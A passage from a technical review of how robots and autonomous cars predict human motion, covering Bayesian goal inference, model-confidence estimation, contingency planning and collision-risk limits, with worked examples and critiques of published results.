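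The paper then proposes that the robot guard against both possibilities until T_max, after which it will be able to tell which one is true. The formula doesn't support this. Suppose the robot may need up to 11 seconds to identify the goal of a person going to g₁, but only 3 for a person going to g₂. Under the formula, the robot would stop guarding against both goals after 3 seconds, although it could need another 8 to identify that someone is going to g₁.

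With a badly wrong prior the formula fails completely. If the robot starts with 0.99 on g₂ and the person is going to g₁, the belief in g₂ is above 0.9 before the first observation, so the time needed to learn g₂ is zero. The smaller of the two times is then also zero, and the robot would never guard against g₁ at all. Bajcsy and colleagues use the larger value in the later version:

t_b = max{T_max(g₁), T_max(g₂)}

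A safe planner needs this version, and the minimum in the earlier paper is probably a mistake. The same example shows that the robot cannot just wait until its belief in some goal exceeds 0.9, because with a confident wrong prior it would commit to the wrong goal immediately.

### Planning for both goals until the robot can tell them apart

Bajcsy and colleagues used t_b in a simulated autonomous car that has to turn left at a crossing without signals. An oncoming human driver may go straight or turn left. Avoiding both of the driver's possible paths throughout its plan makes the car slow.

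A contingency planner, which they adapted from a 2013 method by Hardy and Campbell, avoids both paths only until a branching time, t_b. After that it has a separate plan for each goal. It chooses the whole set of paths at once by minimising

J_shared(path up to t_b) + Σ b(g)·J_branch(path after t_b, g)

The shared cost penalises collisions with either of the driver's paths, and each branch cost penalises collisions with only one. If t_b is too early, the car can reach the branching point still unsure which path the driver will take and unable to avoid both. A wrong prior makes this more likely because it delays recognition of the driver's true goal. It also leads the planner to give the branch for that goal very little weight when choosing the first part of the car's path.

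The car updated its belief every 0.089 seconds and counted a goal as identified at a belief of 0.9. The simulated driver could choose only among turning rates with a probability of at least 0.27 under the true goal. For comparison, one version of the planner branched after 0.33 seconds, which leaves time for three updates. The simulations varied the starting speeds of both cars, the driver's goal and the prior. The average results were:

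| Planner | Prior | Distance left to the car's goal (m) | Smallest gap between the cars (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids both paths throughout | not used | 6.88 | 0.73 |
| Branches after 0.33 s | correct | 5.13 | 0.19 |
| Branches after 0.33 s | uniform | 6.10 | −0.76 |
| Branches after 0.33 s | wrong | 5.13 | −1.55 |
| Branches at the maximum time | correct | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| Branches at the maximum time | uniform | 3.42 | 0.55 |
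| Branches at the maximum time | wrong | 5.25 | 0.54 |

A negative gap means the cars overlapped. With early branching, a wrong prior led to collisions. With branching at the maximum time, the average gap hardly depended on the prior, but the car made less progress with the wrong prior, ending 5.25 metres from its goal rather than 2.33. It still ended closer than it did with the planner that avoided both paths throughout.

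The averages do not show that every run was safe. For the planner that branched at the maximum time, the standard deviation of the gap was between 0.77 and 0.88 metres, which is more than the average gap. The planner that avoided both paths throughout had a similar spread, so some of the variation probably comes from difficult starting positions. The method also computes only the first time at which the belief reaches 0.9. A driver who wavered afterwards could lower the belief again before the branching point, so the car would need to check it there. Neither the method nor this check helps if the driver has a goal that is not on the list.

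### When people change their minds

So far the person has kept the same goal. If the goal changes, the evidence the robot has already collected becomes a wrong prior for the new goal, and the longer the person has walked towards the old goal, the worse that prior is. Suppose the person in the running example takes ten steps towards g₂, then decides to go to g₁. The ten steps put 20 nats in favour of g₂, and the robot must see twelve steps towards g₁ before its belief in g₁ reaches 0.9. After a hundred steps towards g₂, it would need to see 102.

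The usual remedy is a transition model, which gives the probability that the person switches goals between one observation and the next. Before each Bayesian update, the robot mixes the beliefs:

b⁻(g₁) = (1 − s)·b(g₁) + s·b(g₂)

where s is the probability of a switch. It then applies Bayes' rule to b⁻ instead of b. With s = 0.05, the belief in g₁ can never be below 0.05 at the start of an update, so it cannot lock in, and even a listed goal with a prior of zero can recover. In the equation by Bansal and colleagues, the term k(b) plays this part.

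Mixing also discards evidence. Each round pulls the belief back towards 50/50, whether or not the person has changed their mind. If the goals are far apart, a single step supplies more evidence than the mixing removes. If they are close together, the losses can match the gains while the robot is still unsure:

| Probability of a switch per step | Steps to 0.9 after a change of mind, goals 90° apart | Highest belief in the true goal, 90° apart | Highest belief, 20° apart |
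|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 after ten steps, 102 after a hundred | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 after either | 0.998 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 3 after either | 0.992 | 0.71 |

The last two columns are for a person who walks straight towards the true goal. With s = 0.05 and goals 20° apart, the robot's belief in that goal levels off at 0.71, so a contingency planner that branches only once the belief reaches 0.9 would never branch.

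Changing goals also undermine the branching plan's assumption that the robot can stop guarding against the other goal once it has identified the person's. If people switch goals with a probability of 0.05 per step, the person has a 14% chance of switching within the next three steps, so the robot still has to be able to replan after it has committed.

A fixed switching probability makes the robot forget earlier actions at a constant rate. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the robot instead looks for a change of goal and then works out which of the person's earlier actions still matter. The person and the robot take turns preparing a meal in a kitchen. Chopped vegetables can go into a salad or a stew, so some work done for the old recipe may still count towards the new one.

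The robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions and compares each with a bank of known ways to make each recipe. If no subset fits any recipe, it concludes that the person has switched recipes. It then drops past actions, starting with those used in the fewest recipes, until the remaining actions and the latest one fit a single recipe. The robot also chooses its own actions to help identify the goal. It does the jobs common to many recipes, and since nobody can repeat an action, the person is left with the jobs that distinguish one recipe from another.

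Ghose and colleagues tested this in simulation on all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, with three trials each. One simulated cook never changed recipe, one changed once and made no mistakes, and one changed once and had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. They compared their method mainly with Jain and Argall's 2018 Bayesian filter, which uses a transition model like the one above. When the cook kept to one recipe, both methods made their last wrong guess around the middle of the task. When the cook switched recipes, their method settled on the right one sooner than the filter and guessed correctly more often. It also added few unnecessary steps to a task that took 28.7 steps on average.

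These results do not show that selective memory is better than a transition model, because the new method also acts to bring about informative actions, while the filter only watches for them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of memory. Ghose and colleagues note that Bayesian inference is not inherently limited to passive watching. They also ran a single case on a physical robot, in which one of the researchers played the cook and switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The new method recognised the change quickly, but the filter had trouble doing so until the last step.

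A robot among pedestrians would probably gain less from this approach. When someone turns round, their earlier steps carry little evidence about the new destination, so remembering them selectively would help little. The robot also cannot walk the ambiguous part of a route for someone, the way it can chop vegetables for them. Each decision also took 2 to 5 seconds on a fast graphics processor, and a pedestrian walks 2 to 5 metres in that time.

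## How does a wrong forecast become an unsafe plan?

A wrong belief causes harm only when the robot acts on it. Planners treat a place as free space if a person is unlikely to be there, so a plan is unsafe when the forecast gives a low probability to the place where the person will actually walk and the robot's route goes through it.

### What the planner treats as free

The robot in the work by Bansal and colleagues avoids a set of positions. For each future time t + τ it collects

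K(τ) = {x : P(x(t+τ) | x(t)) > ε}

where ε is the state threshold, and it looks for a route that stays outside K(τ) at every τ. The right value of ε depends on how the robot divides up the floor. Halving the side of each grid cell leaves about a quarter of the probability in each, so the same ε then frees more of the room. For their comparisons, Bansal and colleagues picked ε to capture 95% of the forecast. If that means 95% of the probability, even a person who follows the model exactly will be outside the set about one time in 20.

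Fisac and colleagues limit the probability of a collision instead. For each point on a candidate path, their planner adds up the probabilities of all the human positions that would put the quadcopter inside a 30-centimetre square centred on the person. It rejects the point if the total exceeds 1%. The planner enlarges the square to allow for the furthest the quadcopter could stray from its planned path.

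That allowance holds whatever the person does, but the 1% limit bounds the risk only from people who behave as the model describes. As Fisac and colleagues point out, a safety guarantee depends on the model behind it. The limit therefore doesn't cover a person walking to an unlisted goal.

### The corridor straight ahead

Suppose the person in the running example walks straight ahead to the unlisted goal g₃. The robot has to decide whether it may use a corridor that extends 5° to either side of the person's path.

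If the goal stays fixed and the errors are independent, the average of n headings under g₁ has a mean of +45° and a standard deviation of 45°/√n, which is 15° after nine steps. The corridor then lies between 2.7 and 3.3 standard deviations from the direction of g₁, so its probability under g₁ is 0.34%. By symmetry, its probability under g₂ is the same, so the model's forecast is 0.34% for any belief over the two goals.

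| Steps ahead | Spread of the average heading | Probability of the ±5° corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 5.4% |
| 3 | 26° | 3.5% |
| 6 | 18° | 1.1% |
| 7 | 17° | 0.8% |
| 9 | 15° | 0.3% |

With a 1% limit, the corridor is therefore open from the seventh step onwards. Nine metres from the person, it is about 1.6 metres wide, enough for a small robot to drive along. These probabilities cover all movement in that direction, at any distance, so the probability at any single spot in the corridor is even lower.

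The real risk is much higher. The probability that the person is in the corridor after nine steps is 26% if their headings vary around 0° with the 45° of noise that the model assumes, and 100% if they walk straight ahead. Bansal and colleagues report a collision in a simulation with this arrangement of goals.

The calculation again assumes distant goals. It also treats the direction from the starting point as the average of the headings, which is accurate when the headings vary little but only approximate for 45° of noise. The 0.3% is therefore a rough estimate, though good enough to compare with a 1% limit.

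The assumption of independent errors matters more. If people picked one heading at the start and kept to it, the spread would stay at 45° and the corridor's probability would stay at 5.4% at every distance, so a 1% limit would never permit its use. Sampling independent headings more often narrows the forecast. At ten a second, the average heading over three seconds has a spread of only 8°, and even a corridor of ±15° gets a probability of about 0.01%. The double counting that made the belief overconfident therefore also makes the forecast too narrow.

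### The risk of a whole path

A path can lead to a conflict at any of its points, so the planner needs the probability of at least one conflict along the way:

P(conflict) = 1 − Π P(no conflict at τ | no conflict before τ)

An exact answer requires the joint probability of all the person's future positions, which takes too long to compute in flight. Treating the moments as independent would be unrealistic and too cautious, because someone who is clear of the robot now will probably be clear of it a moment later. Fisac and colleagues use the largest risk at any single time instead:

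P(conflict) ≈ max over τ of P(conflict at τ)

The method sets all but one of the conditional probabilities of avoiding a collision to 1, which gives a lower bound on the path's risk. The exception can be at any moment, so the method uses the highest of these bounds.

The approximation is still a lower bound, so it can underestimate a path's risk. Suppose a path has five moments with a risk of 0.9% each. The path's total risk is 0.9% if the same human movements cause the conflict at all five, but it can be as high as 4.5% if different movements cause each conflict. The approximation gives 0.9% in both cases, so the path meets a 1% limit even when its total risk is 4.5%.

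Uncertainty about the goal makes the higher figure more likely. If a robot crosses the path to g₁ and later the path to g₂, with a 0.9% risk at each crossing, the two risks add up to about 1.8%, because a person heading for g₁ will not be at the second crossing. The approximation is therefore least reliable when the robot's route passes in front of several goals and the robot doesn't know which one the person has chosen.

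### When replanning comes too late

Fisac and colleagues answer that the robot keeps replanning. It never has to finish a path that looked safe at the start, because it can change course when the estimated risk rises. That works only if the estimate rises while the robot still has time to stop. A robot that moves at speed v, brakes at a rate a and reacts after a delay t_d needs a warning at least

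t_min = t_d + v/(2a)

before it would enter the person's path. The delay includes sensing, updating the forecast and finding a new plan.

Suppose a delivery cart is about to cross in front of the person walking to g₃. It moves at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and reacts after half a second, so it needs two seconds' warning to stop before the crossing point. With one independent heading per second, the model's estimated risk that the person will pass within half a metre of that point exceeds 1% when the person is about 6 metres away, which gives the cart six seconds. With ten independent headings per second, the risk is still only 0.1% at 2 metres and passes 1% at about 1.5 metres, which gives the cart 1.5 seconds, too little time to stop.

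With the same delay and braking, a quadcopter flying at 0.25 metres per second would need only 0.75 seconds to stop. Replanning therefore protects the slow robot that Fisac and colleagues used better than it would protect a faster one. Stopping also helps only if the robot has not yet entered the corridor. A robot already in the corridor has to move out of the way, because Fisac and colleagues assume that the person won't step aside.

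### Errors that cost nothing

A forecast can be badly wrong without affecting the robot's plan. If the forecast is that the person will go to g₂ and they go to g₁, the predicted position may be off by several metres, but this doesn't matter to a robot that is behind them and driving away. The usual measure of accuracy, average displacement error, doesn't distinguish errors that affect the plan from errors that don't, because it averages the distance between the predicted and actual positions regardless of where the robot is.

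Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, measure an error by its effect on the robot's decision. After an encounter, when everyone's movements are known, they compute

regret = max over a of R(a, h) − R(â, h)

where h is what the people did, â is what the robot did, and R is the reward that the robot's planner assigns. If the robot could not have done better with a perfect forecast, the regret is zero.

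Raw rewards can be hard to compare between scenes. In one simulated scene, the robot collided with a stopped truck after wrongly expecting it to move off. In another, it swerved hard to avoid traffic. The regret was 11.4 for the collision and 11.7 for the swerve, so the collision ranked as slightly less serious. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities by applying the noisily rational model's exponential rule to the robot's actions. Regret is then the gap in probability between the best action and the one taken, which is 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

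In a test of 96 simulated driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, only 35% of the 20 scenes with the largest displacement errors were also among the 20 with the highest regret. In one scene that only the displacement error picked out, the robot kept predicting that a faraway car would change lanes, which made no difference to its driving. A trial with a small wheeled robot and a pedestrian gave a similar result. Regret was 0.307 when a wrong forecast brought the robot and pedestrian unexpectedly close, 0.053 when a wrong forecast didn't matter, and 0.078 in an ordinary encounter.

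An older measure compares the reward the robot received with the rewards it had predicted. This measure classified all 96 scenes as failures, probably because the simulated drivers behaved differently from those in the predictor's training data. A misspecified model can therefore make a test unreliable if the test depends on that model's predictions.

Nakamura and colleagues also retrained the predictor on selected scenes. In held-out scenes with high regret, the total cost of collisions changed as follows:

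| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 |

Of the sets of 20, the high-regret scenes were clearly the most useful. The paper calls them competitive with the full set, but that is too favorable on this measure because the remaining collision cost was three times as high as with the full set. There were also only three held-out scenes of this kind.

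Regret is a limited measure of safety. It holds the people's movements fixed, although they might have moved differently if the robot had taken a different path. It also depends on the planner's reward, so if that reward puts too little weight on keeping distance, regret will be low even when the robot comes close to people. And it can be computed only once the people's movements are known, so it cannot warn the robot during an encounter.

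*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to a simulated agent's belief about which goal was active. In 240 episodes, the agent walked into a hazard 35 times and ran out of time 8 times. The outcome depended on whether the belief flipped when the agent had to choose a direction, which the total prediction error did not reflect.

### Does a more accurate forecast make a better plan?

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, compared eight predictors in a traffic simulator. They paired each one with a simple planner and with one that plans under uncertainty, and ran 50 scenarios per predictor in each experiment. Displacement error on recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance, a combined score for safety, speed and smoothness. Error measured while the planner was driving the car with the predictor's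 forecasts correlated much more strongly with performance.

Tran and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to the way other road users respond to the car. A predictor changes how the car drives, which changes what others do, and a recording cannot capture those changes. They estimate that these responses account for 77% of the discrepancy with the simple planner and 70% with the other planner. By the same method, allowing for several possible futures also accounts for 70% with the simple planner, so the two explanations must overlap.

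Computing time also affected the scores. When the simulator ran in real time, a constant-velocity predictor that took a millisecond scored 0.75, while two predictors that took almost a quarter of a second scored about 0.53. With thirty times as long to compute, the two slower predictors scored nearly 0.7.

Trials with mobile robots also suggest that more accurate forecasts do not always lead to better navigation. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (2023) found that a learned predictor was clearly more accurate than a constant-velocity model but did not make a real robot navigate better. *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025) reports the best navigation among the methods it compared, using a predictor that was not consistently the most accurate. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) suggests a reason, which is that forecasts with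 the same average error can be wrong about different things, such as the person's speed or how directly they walk. If a robot plans to cross behind someone, a one-metre error may not affect it when the person is further ahead than predicted, but will when the person is further back.

The planner can matter as much as the predictor. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested predictors in 50 traffic scenes selected for close interaction. A simple planner avoided only each road user's most probable path, while a contingency planner allowed for several paths. One predictor replayed what the other road users actually did, so its forecasts were perfect.

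| Predictor | Collisions, simple planner | Collisions, contingency planner | Mean speed, simple (m/s) | Mean speed, contingency (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 12% | 2% | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| Wayformer, the most accurate learned model | 14% | 6% | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| MTR | 12% | 8% | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| MTR-Mini, with 86% fewer parameters than MTR | 16% | 2% | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Simple extrapolation of current motion | 18% | 4% | 8.9 | 7.9 |

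Even with perfect forecasts, the simple planner collided in six of the 50 scenes. The differences between predictors are less certain because each scene counts for two percentage points and the other road users replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the car.

Bouzidi and colleagues also found that the simple planner did badly when forecasts jumped from one moment to the next. In the running example, a planner that followed only the more probable goal would have this problem whenever the person's sway changed which goal that was. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such jumps and driving performance, so the effect probably depends on the planner.

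Forecast accuracy still matters. Nakamura and colleagues found that better forecasts were associated with better driving in the high-regret scenes. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) recommends measures that penalise hazardous errors more heavily than harmless ones.

### The cost of caution

A forecast that is too wide, combined with a strict collision limit, can leave the robot without a route, just as the full forward reachable set can. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and liveness, the robot's ability to get anything done. In the experiment by Bouzidi and colleagues, the contingency planner was slower than the simple one with every predictor. With perfect forecasts, it was slower by 0.6 metres per second, about 7%, and had one collision instead of six. That seems worthwhile for a car, but the same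 caution could stop a robot from moving at all in a narrow corridor.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible case of excessive caution. It compares published results for systems that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. One system, SafeDrive, had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but ranked fifth of eight in simulated driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the scoring rules used in this comparison count slow driving separately.

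In the running example, lowering the collision limit from 1% to 0.3% would protect the person walking to g₃ at nine steps by closing the ±5° corridor. But the model treats a 45° miss on either side of g₁ the same, so the lower limit would also close nearly every direction within 87° of straight ahead, which is almost the whole half of the room in front of the person. The limit would still be too high for longer forecasts, because the model's probability for the corridor falls to 0.1% after twelve steps and continues to shrink.

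## Can the robot notice that its model is failing?

A stricter collision limit makes the robot more cautious around everyone, including people who behave just as its model predicts. It would be better for the robot to be more cautious only around people whose motion the model predicts badly. The evidence for a bad fit is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, the probability of the observed motion under the model, which the robot normally discards. Fisac and colleagues use this evidence by treating the model confidence, β, as unknown and inferring it together with the goal. This works well when a person moves away from every listed goal, but much less well when an unlisted goal lies in roughly the same direction as a listed one.

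### Inferring β together with the goal

The robot starts with a short list of possible values of β and gives a probability to every pair of goal and β. After each step u, it updates all the pairs at once:

b′(g, β) = P(u | x, g; β)·b(g, β) / Σ P(u | x, g̃; β̃)·b(g̃, β̃)

where the sum runs over all pairs. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Bajcsy later found that five were enough to improve clearly on a fixed value.

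In the running example, a one-metre step at an angle θ from the direction of a goal brings the person cos θ metres closer to it. Under the noisily rational model, the density of that heading is

P(u | g; β) = exp(β·cos θ) / (2π·I₀(β))

where I₀ is a modified Bessel function, which makes the density over all headings add up to 1. Because of this denominator, a low β can fit better than a high one. A high β concentrates the density on headings close to the goal and leaves very little for the rest. For a step that misses the goal by 45°, the density per radian is 0.16 with β = 0.05, 0.29 with β = 2 and 0.07 with β = 10.

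Suppose the robot considers these three values and gives all six pairs the same probability at the start. The table shows its beliefs after the person has kept to one heading for five steps:

| Heading | β = 0.05 | β = 2 | β = 10 | Belief in g₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +45°, straight to g₁ | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| +10°, to an unlisted goal | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 0°, to the unlisted goal g₃ | 0.06 | 0.94 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |
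| 180°, away from both goals | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |

The robot now forecasts positions by averaging over the pairs instead of over the goals alone. For the person who walks away from both goals, nearly all the weight is on β = 0.05, so the forecast spreads almost equally in every direction. This wider forecast is the main advantage over a tempered posterior, which weakens the evidence about the goal but doesn't necessarily change the forecast for each goal.

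### Letting confidence change

A person may fit the model for a while and then stop fitting it, for instance on reaching a spill that the robot cannot see. Bajcsy therefore assumes that β may change between observations. With a small probability ε_s, it is drawn again from the initial distribution b₀, and otherwise it stays the same:

b⁻(β) = (1 − ε_s)·b(β) + ε_s·b₀(β)

The robot then applies Bayes' rule to b⁻. (The thesis writes ε for this probability, which is unrelated to the state threshold.) The smoothing gives old observations less weight than recent ones, much as the transition model does for people who change goals.

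Smoothing can help the robot notice much sooner that its model is failing. Suppose the robot knows that the goal is g₁ and considers only β = 0.05 and β = 10, with equal initial probabilities. The person walks straight towards g₁ for ten steps and then turns 45° off course. Without smoothing, β = 0.05 becomes the more probable value only after 23 steps on the new course. With ε_s = 0.05, this takes four steps.

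Bajcsy correctly states that a higher ε_s makes the robot forget faster, but later recommends a small ε_s for fast adaptation, which is probably a slip.

When there are too many goals or other parameters to track with a joint belief, Fisac and colleagues suggest keeping a single best estimate of them and inferring only β. The robot can then use a fall in β to decide when to estimate the other parameters again.

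### Trials on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people in three settings. In the first, people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list. In the second, they walked to the same goal but had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. In the third, they walked in a triangle, to two listed goals and then back to the starting point, which was not on the list.

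A simulated quadcopter flew to its own destination while the software replayed each walk. One version of the robot inferred β, another fixed it at 0.05, and a third fixed it at 10.

| Setting | Smallest distance to the person | Quadcopter's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, no obstacle | similar for all three | similar for all three |
| Unmodelled spill | larger with inferred β than with either fixed value | shorter with inferred β |
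| Unlisted goal | similar for all three | several seconds shorter with inferred β |

The paper concludes that inferring β makes the robot both safer and more efficient when the model is missing an obstacle or a goal. The distances support the safety claim only for the missing obstacle. With the unlisted goal, the benefit was shorter travel time, but only the last of the three legs went to that goal, and the total time doesn't show how much of the saving came from that leg.

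The comparison also includes no moderate fixed value of β, so the trials can't show whether inferring β would work better than a well-chosen constant such as β = 2.

The walks were recordings, so the people in them could not slow down, step aside or be startled by the quadcopter. The journal version of this work, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), also demonstrated a small real quadcopter flying safely in the same space as a pedestrian.

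### Unlisted goals that look reasonable

In the table of beliefs above, the robot becomes 94% sure that the person walking to g₃ has β = 2. The running example already assumed about this much noise, so the robot has no reason to become more cautious. With β = 2, the forecast gives the ±5° corridor straight ahead a probability of about 0.4% after nine steps, which is below the 1% limit, so the robot may still use the corridor.

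If the list had contained only 0.05 and 10, the robot would have assigned 99% probability to β = 0.05 after the same five steps. Its inference depends on which values the designer included. A list of ten values from 0.05 to 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, would include 1.7 and 3.1, both of which fit this person better than a value near zero.

In general, the value of β that best fits a series of steps towards a single goal satisfies

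I₁(β) / I₀(β) = average of cos θ

where I₁ is another modified Bessel function. For a person who steadily misses the direction of the nearest listed goal by 20°, the best value is 8.6. It is 2.1 for a miss of 45° and 0.35 for a miss of 80°, and it reaches zero only at 90° or more. In a building with many listed goals, few directions are that far from all of them.

Inferring β also does little to prevent false certainty about the goal. After ten steps at +10°, the odds of g₁ over g₂ are about 130 to 1, compared with 136 to 1 when β is fixed at 2.

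More frequent readings can make the problem worse. At ten readings per second, each step is only 10 centimetres long, and a step that misses the goal by 45° wastes 3 centimetres. The model therefore allows widely scattered headings even with β = 10. If the robot treats the readings as independent, one second of steady walking towards g₃ makes it 96% sure of β = 10, the highest confidence it can have in a model that lacks the person's goal.

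An unlisted goal directly behind a listed one is even harder to detect. Suppose g₁ is a table and the person is going to a door beyond it. Every step towards the table fits the model perfectly, so the robot's confidence is highest just before the person walks past. At β = 10, a one-metre step past the table is about 500 million times less probable than standing still there. The robot will detect that step immediately, but it may already be between the table and the door.

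Bobu and colleagues found a similar problem when they used β to judge how well a robot's model explained demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup and tried to keep the cup away from their bodies. The robot's model included distance from a laptop but not distance from the person. In one arrangement, the robot correctly inferred low confidence. When the person started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that people were trying to keep the cup away from the laptop.

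In a separate study with 12 participants, estimating β did help when people physically corrected the robot for something missing from its model. The robot ended up closer to the behaviour they wanted than one with a fixed β. There was no significant difference when the model already included what they were correcting.

When confidence is low, a robot that learns from corrections can ignore the correction or ask what the person meant, but a robot that moves among people still has to predict where they will go. It also has only one measure of confidence, β, and Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot cannot tell from a low β whether its list of hypotheses or its model of human noise is wrong.

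### How soon the robot can notice

β can fall only after the person has done something improbable under the model. A person who is about to turn towards an unlisted door looks just like one who isn't, so the robot always notices after the deviation has begun.

Bajcsy used reachability analysis to find the shortest time in which a robot could tell from a person's movements that its model of them was wrong. In a simulated bookstore with one modelled goal and a uniform prior, this time ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person started. The delivery cart from the earlier example then needs another two seconds to stop. For the cart to stop in time, a person in the worst starting position would have to begin deviating from the model at least 4.7 seconds before the cart would enter their path, even if they moved in the way that exposed the error fastest.

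In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) found in two simulated traffic scenes that detection can still come early enough to prevent a collision. They applied the idea to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts other drivers' accelerations and turning rates as Gaussian distributions. Their method divides each distribution's covariance by β, which ranges from 0.03 to 1. The prediction is unchanged at β = 1, and its standard deviation is almost six times as large at β = 0.03.

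In both scenes, an autonomous car approached a junction at 21 metres per second. In one, another driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane. In the other, a driver failed to yield at a stop sign while the surrounding cars stayed still.

| Scene | Distance from the stop line when the car detected the danger, without β | With β |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 10.5 m | 52.5 m |
| Stop sign | 5.8 m | 47.8 m |

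The car needs 22 metres to stop, even at its maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared. It therefore collided in both scenes without the confidence estimate, but stopped before the line in both when it used the estimate. In the U-turn scene, detection came two seconds earlier.

These results show what the method can do in favourable cases. Nakamura and Bansal chose situations that were rare in the predictor's training data and tuned the lowest value of β by hand to work in these two scenes. The tests do not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

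### What the robot predicts when it has no confidence

Suppose β has fallen to zero, as it should for a person walking away from every listed goal. The model then draws each new heading at random, independently of the last. These random steps largely cancel each other out, so the forecast is less cautious than it may seem.

Let ℓ = v·Δt be the length of a step. After n steps, the person's distance R from the starting point satisfies

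E[R²] = ℓ²·(n + Σ E[cos(uᵢ − uⱼ)])

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different steps. When the headings are independent and uniformly distributed, every term in the sum is zero. The typical distance, measured as the root mean square, is therefore

√E[R²] = ℓ·√n = v·√(t·Δt)

This grows with the square root of time, while the distance covered by a person who walks steadily is v·t. At 1 metre per second, the difference is as follows:

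| Time | Steady walker | Random forecast, one heading per second | Random forecast, ten headings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 m | 1.0 m | 0.32 m |
| 3 s | 3 m | 1.7 m | 0.55 m |
| 9 s | 9 m | 3.0 m | 0.95 m |

The forecast also depends on the time step, although the person's behaviour does not. With ten headings per second, 99% of the forecast for three seconds ahead lies within a circle with a radius of about 1.2 metres. Someone who keeps walking straight will be 3 metres away by then. A robot can therefore correctly conclude that its model is useless and still plan a path through the place where the person will be.

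This might help explain why, around the spill in the 2018 trials, the robot with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the robot that inferred β, even though a low β is meant to make the robot cautious. Fisac and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Bajcsy describes a related effect. If the planner avoids every position with a probability above zero, it avoids the full forward reachable set for any finite β. With any threshold above zero, the forecast covers a shrinking share of that set as the horizon grows. Bajcsy attributes this to the choice of threshold, but the independence of the steps also contributes. At ten headings per second, the circle containing 99% of the forecast covers only about 15% of the reachable set after three seconds.

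The thesis lists the assumption that actions are independent as a limitation. It suggests that inferring β can compensate for this, but makes the predictions too conservative. However, when a person walks steadily to an unlisted goal, the prediction is not conservative enough.

One remedy would be to make the random walker tend to keep its heading. Suppose the average cosine of the angle between headings in neighbouring steps is 0.9 instead of zero, and decays geometrically with the gap between steps. At ten steps per second, the typical distance after three seconds then rises from 0.55 to 2.0 metres. This is still less than the 3 metres a person would cover by walking straight, but the forecast now gives a realistic probability to someone who does so.

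Nakamura and Bansal avoid the cancellation in another way. They turn the widened distribution into a range of allowed actions and compute every position the other driver could reach with actions in that range. The driver may hold the same extreme action throughout, so the computation includes steady movement. But the range is narrow, covering the central 7.5% of the distribution for each control at whatever β the robot has inferred. At the lowest β, when the robot has the least confidence in its original prediction, this range corresponds to about 41% of the original distribution, so the method still excludes more than half of that prediction's probability.

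### Several people in real time

Keeping a joint belief and a forecast for several people takes a lot of computation. Lu, Bui and colleagues use a graphics processor to speed this up in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026). Their program creates 8,192 simulated copies of the person, draws a goal and a β for each from the current belief, and moves them all forward in parallel.

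For one person and ten prediction steps, each forecast took 0.008 seconds on a graphics processor, a rate of about 125 per second. Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speed-up over a plain Python version on an ordinary processor. A compiled version on the same processor took 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor accounts for a factor of about 29.

In another test, the method ran on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. With five people and 21 listed goals, the system produced 11 forecasts per second, slightly more than its planner needed, and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people, eight goals and a different planner, the system produced 45 forecasts per second and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second.

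At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues then changed the forecast to give almost no probability to fast movement by anyone standing still. This frees space, but it also makes the forecast slower to adjust when someone suddenly starts moving.

Two other choices make the plans less cautious. The planner penalises a position only if the probability of a collision is at least 10%, ten times the limit that Fisac and colleagues used. When two people might reach the same spot, the program keeps the larger probability instead of combining them. If each person has an independent 8% chance of being there, the chance that at least one is there is about 15%, but the program records 8% and applies no penalty.

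Lu and colleagues observed some near misses, which they attribute to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. They do not report how many there were or compare the robot with one that uses a fixed β. The experiment therefore shows that the method is fast enough for a room with five people, but not that it makes the robot safer.

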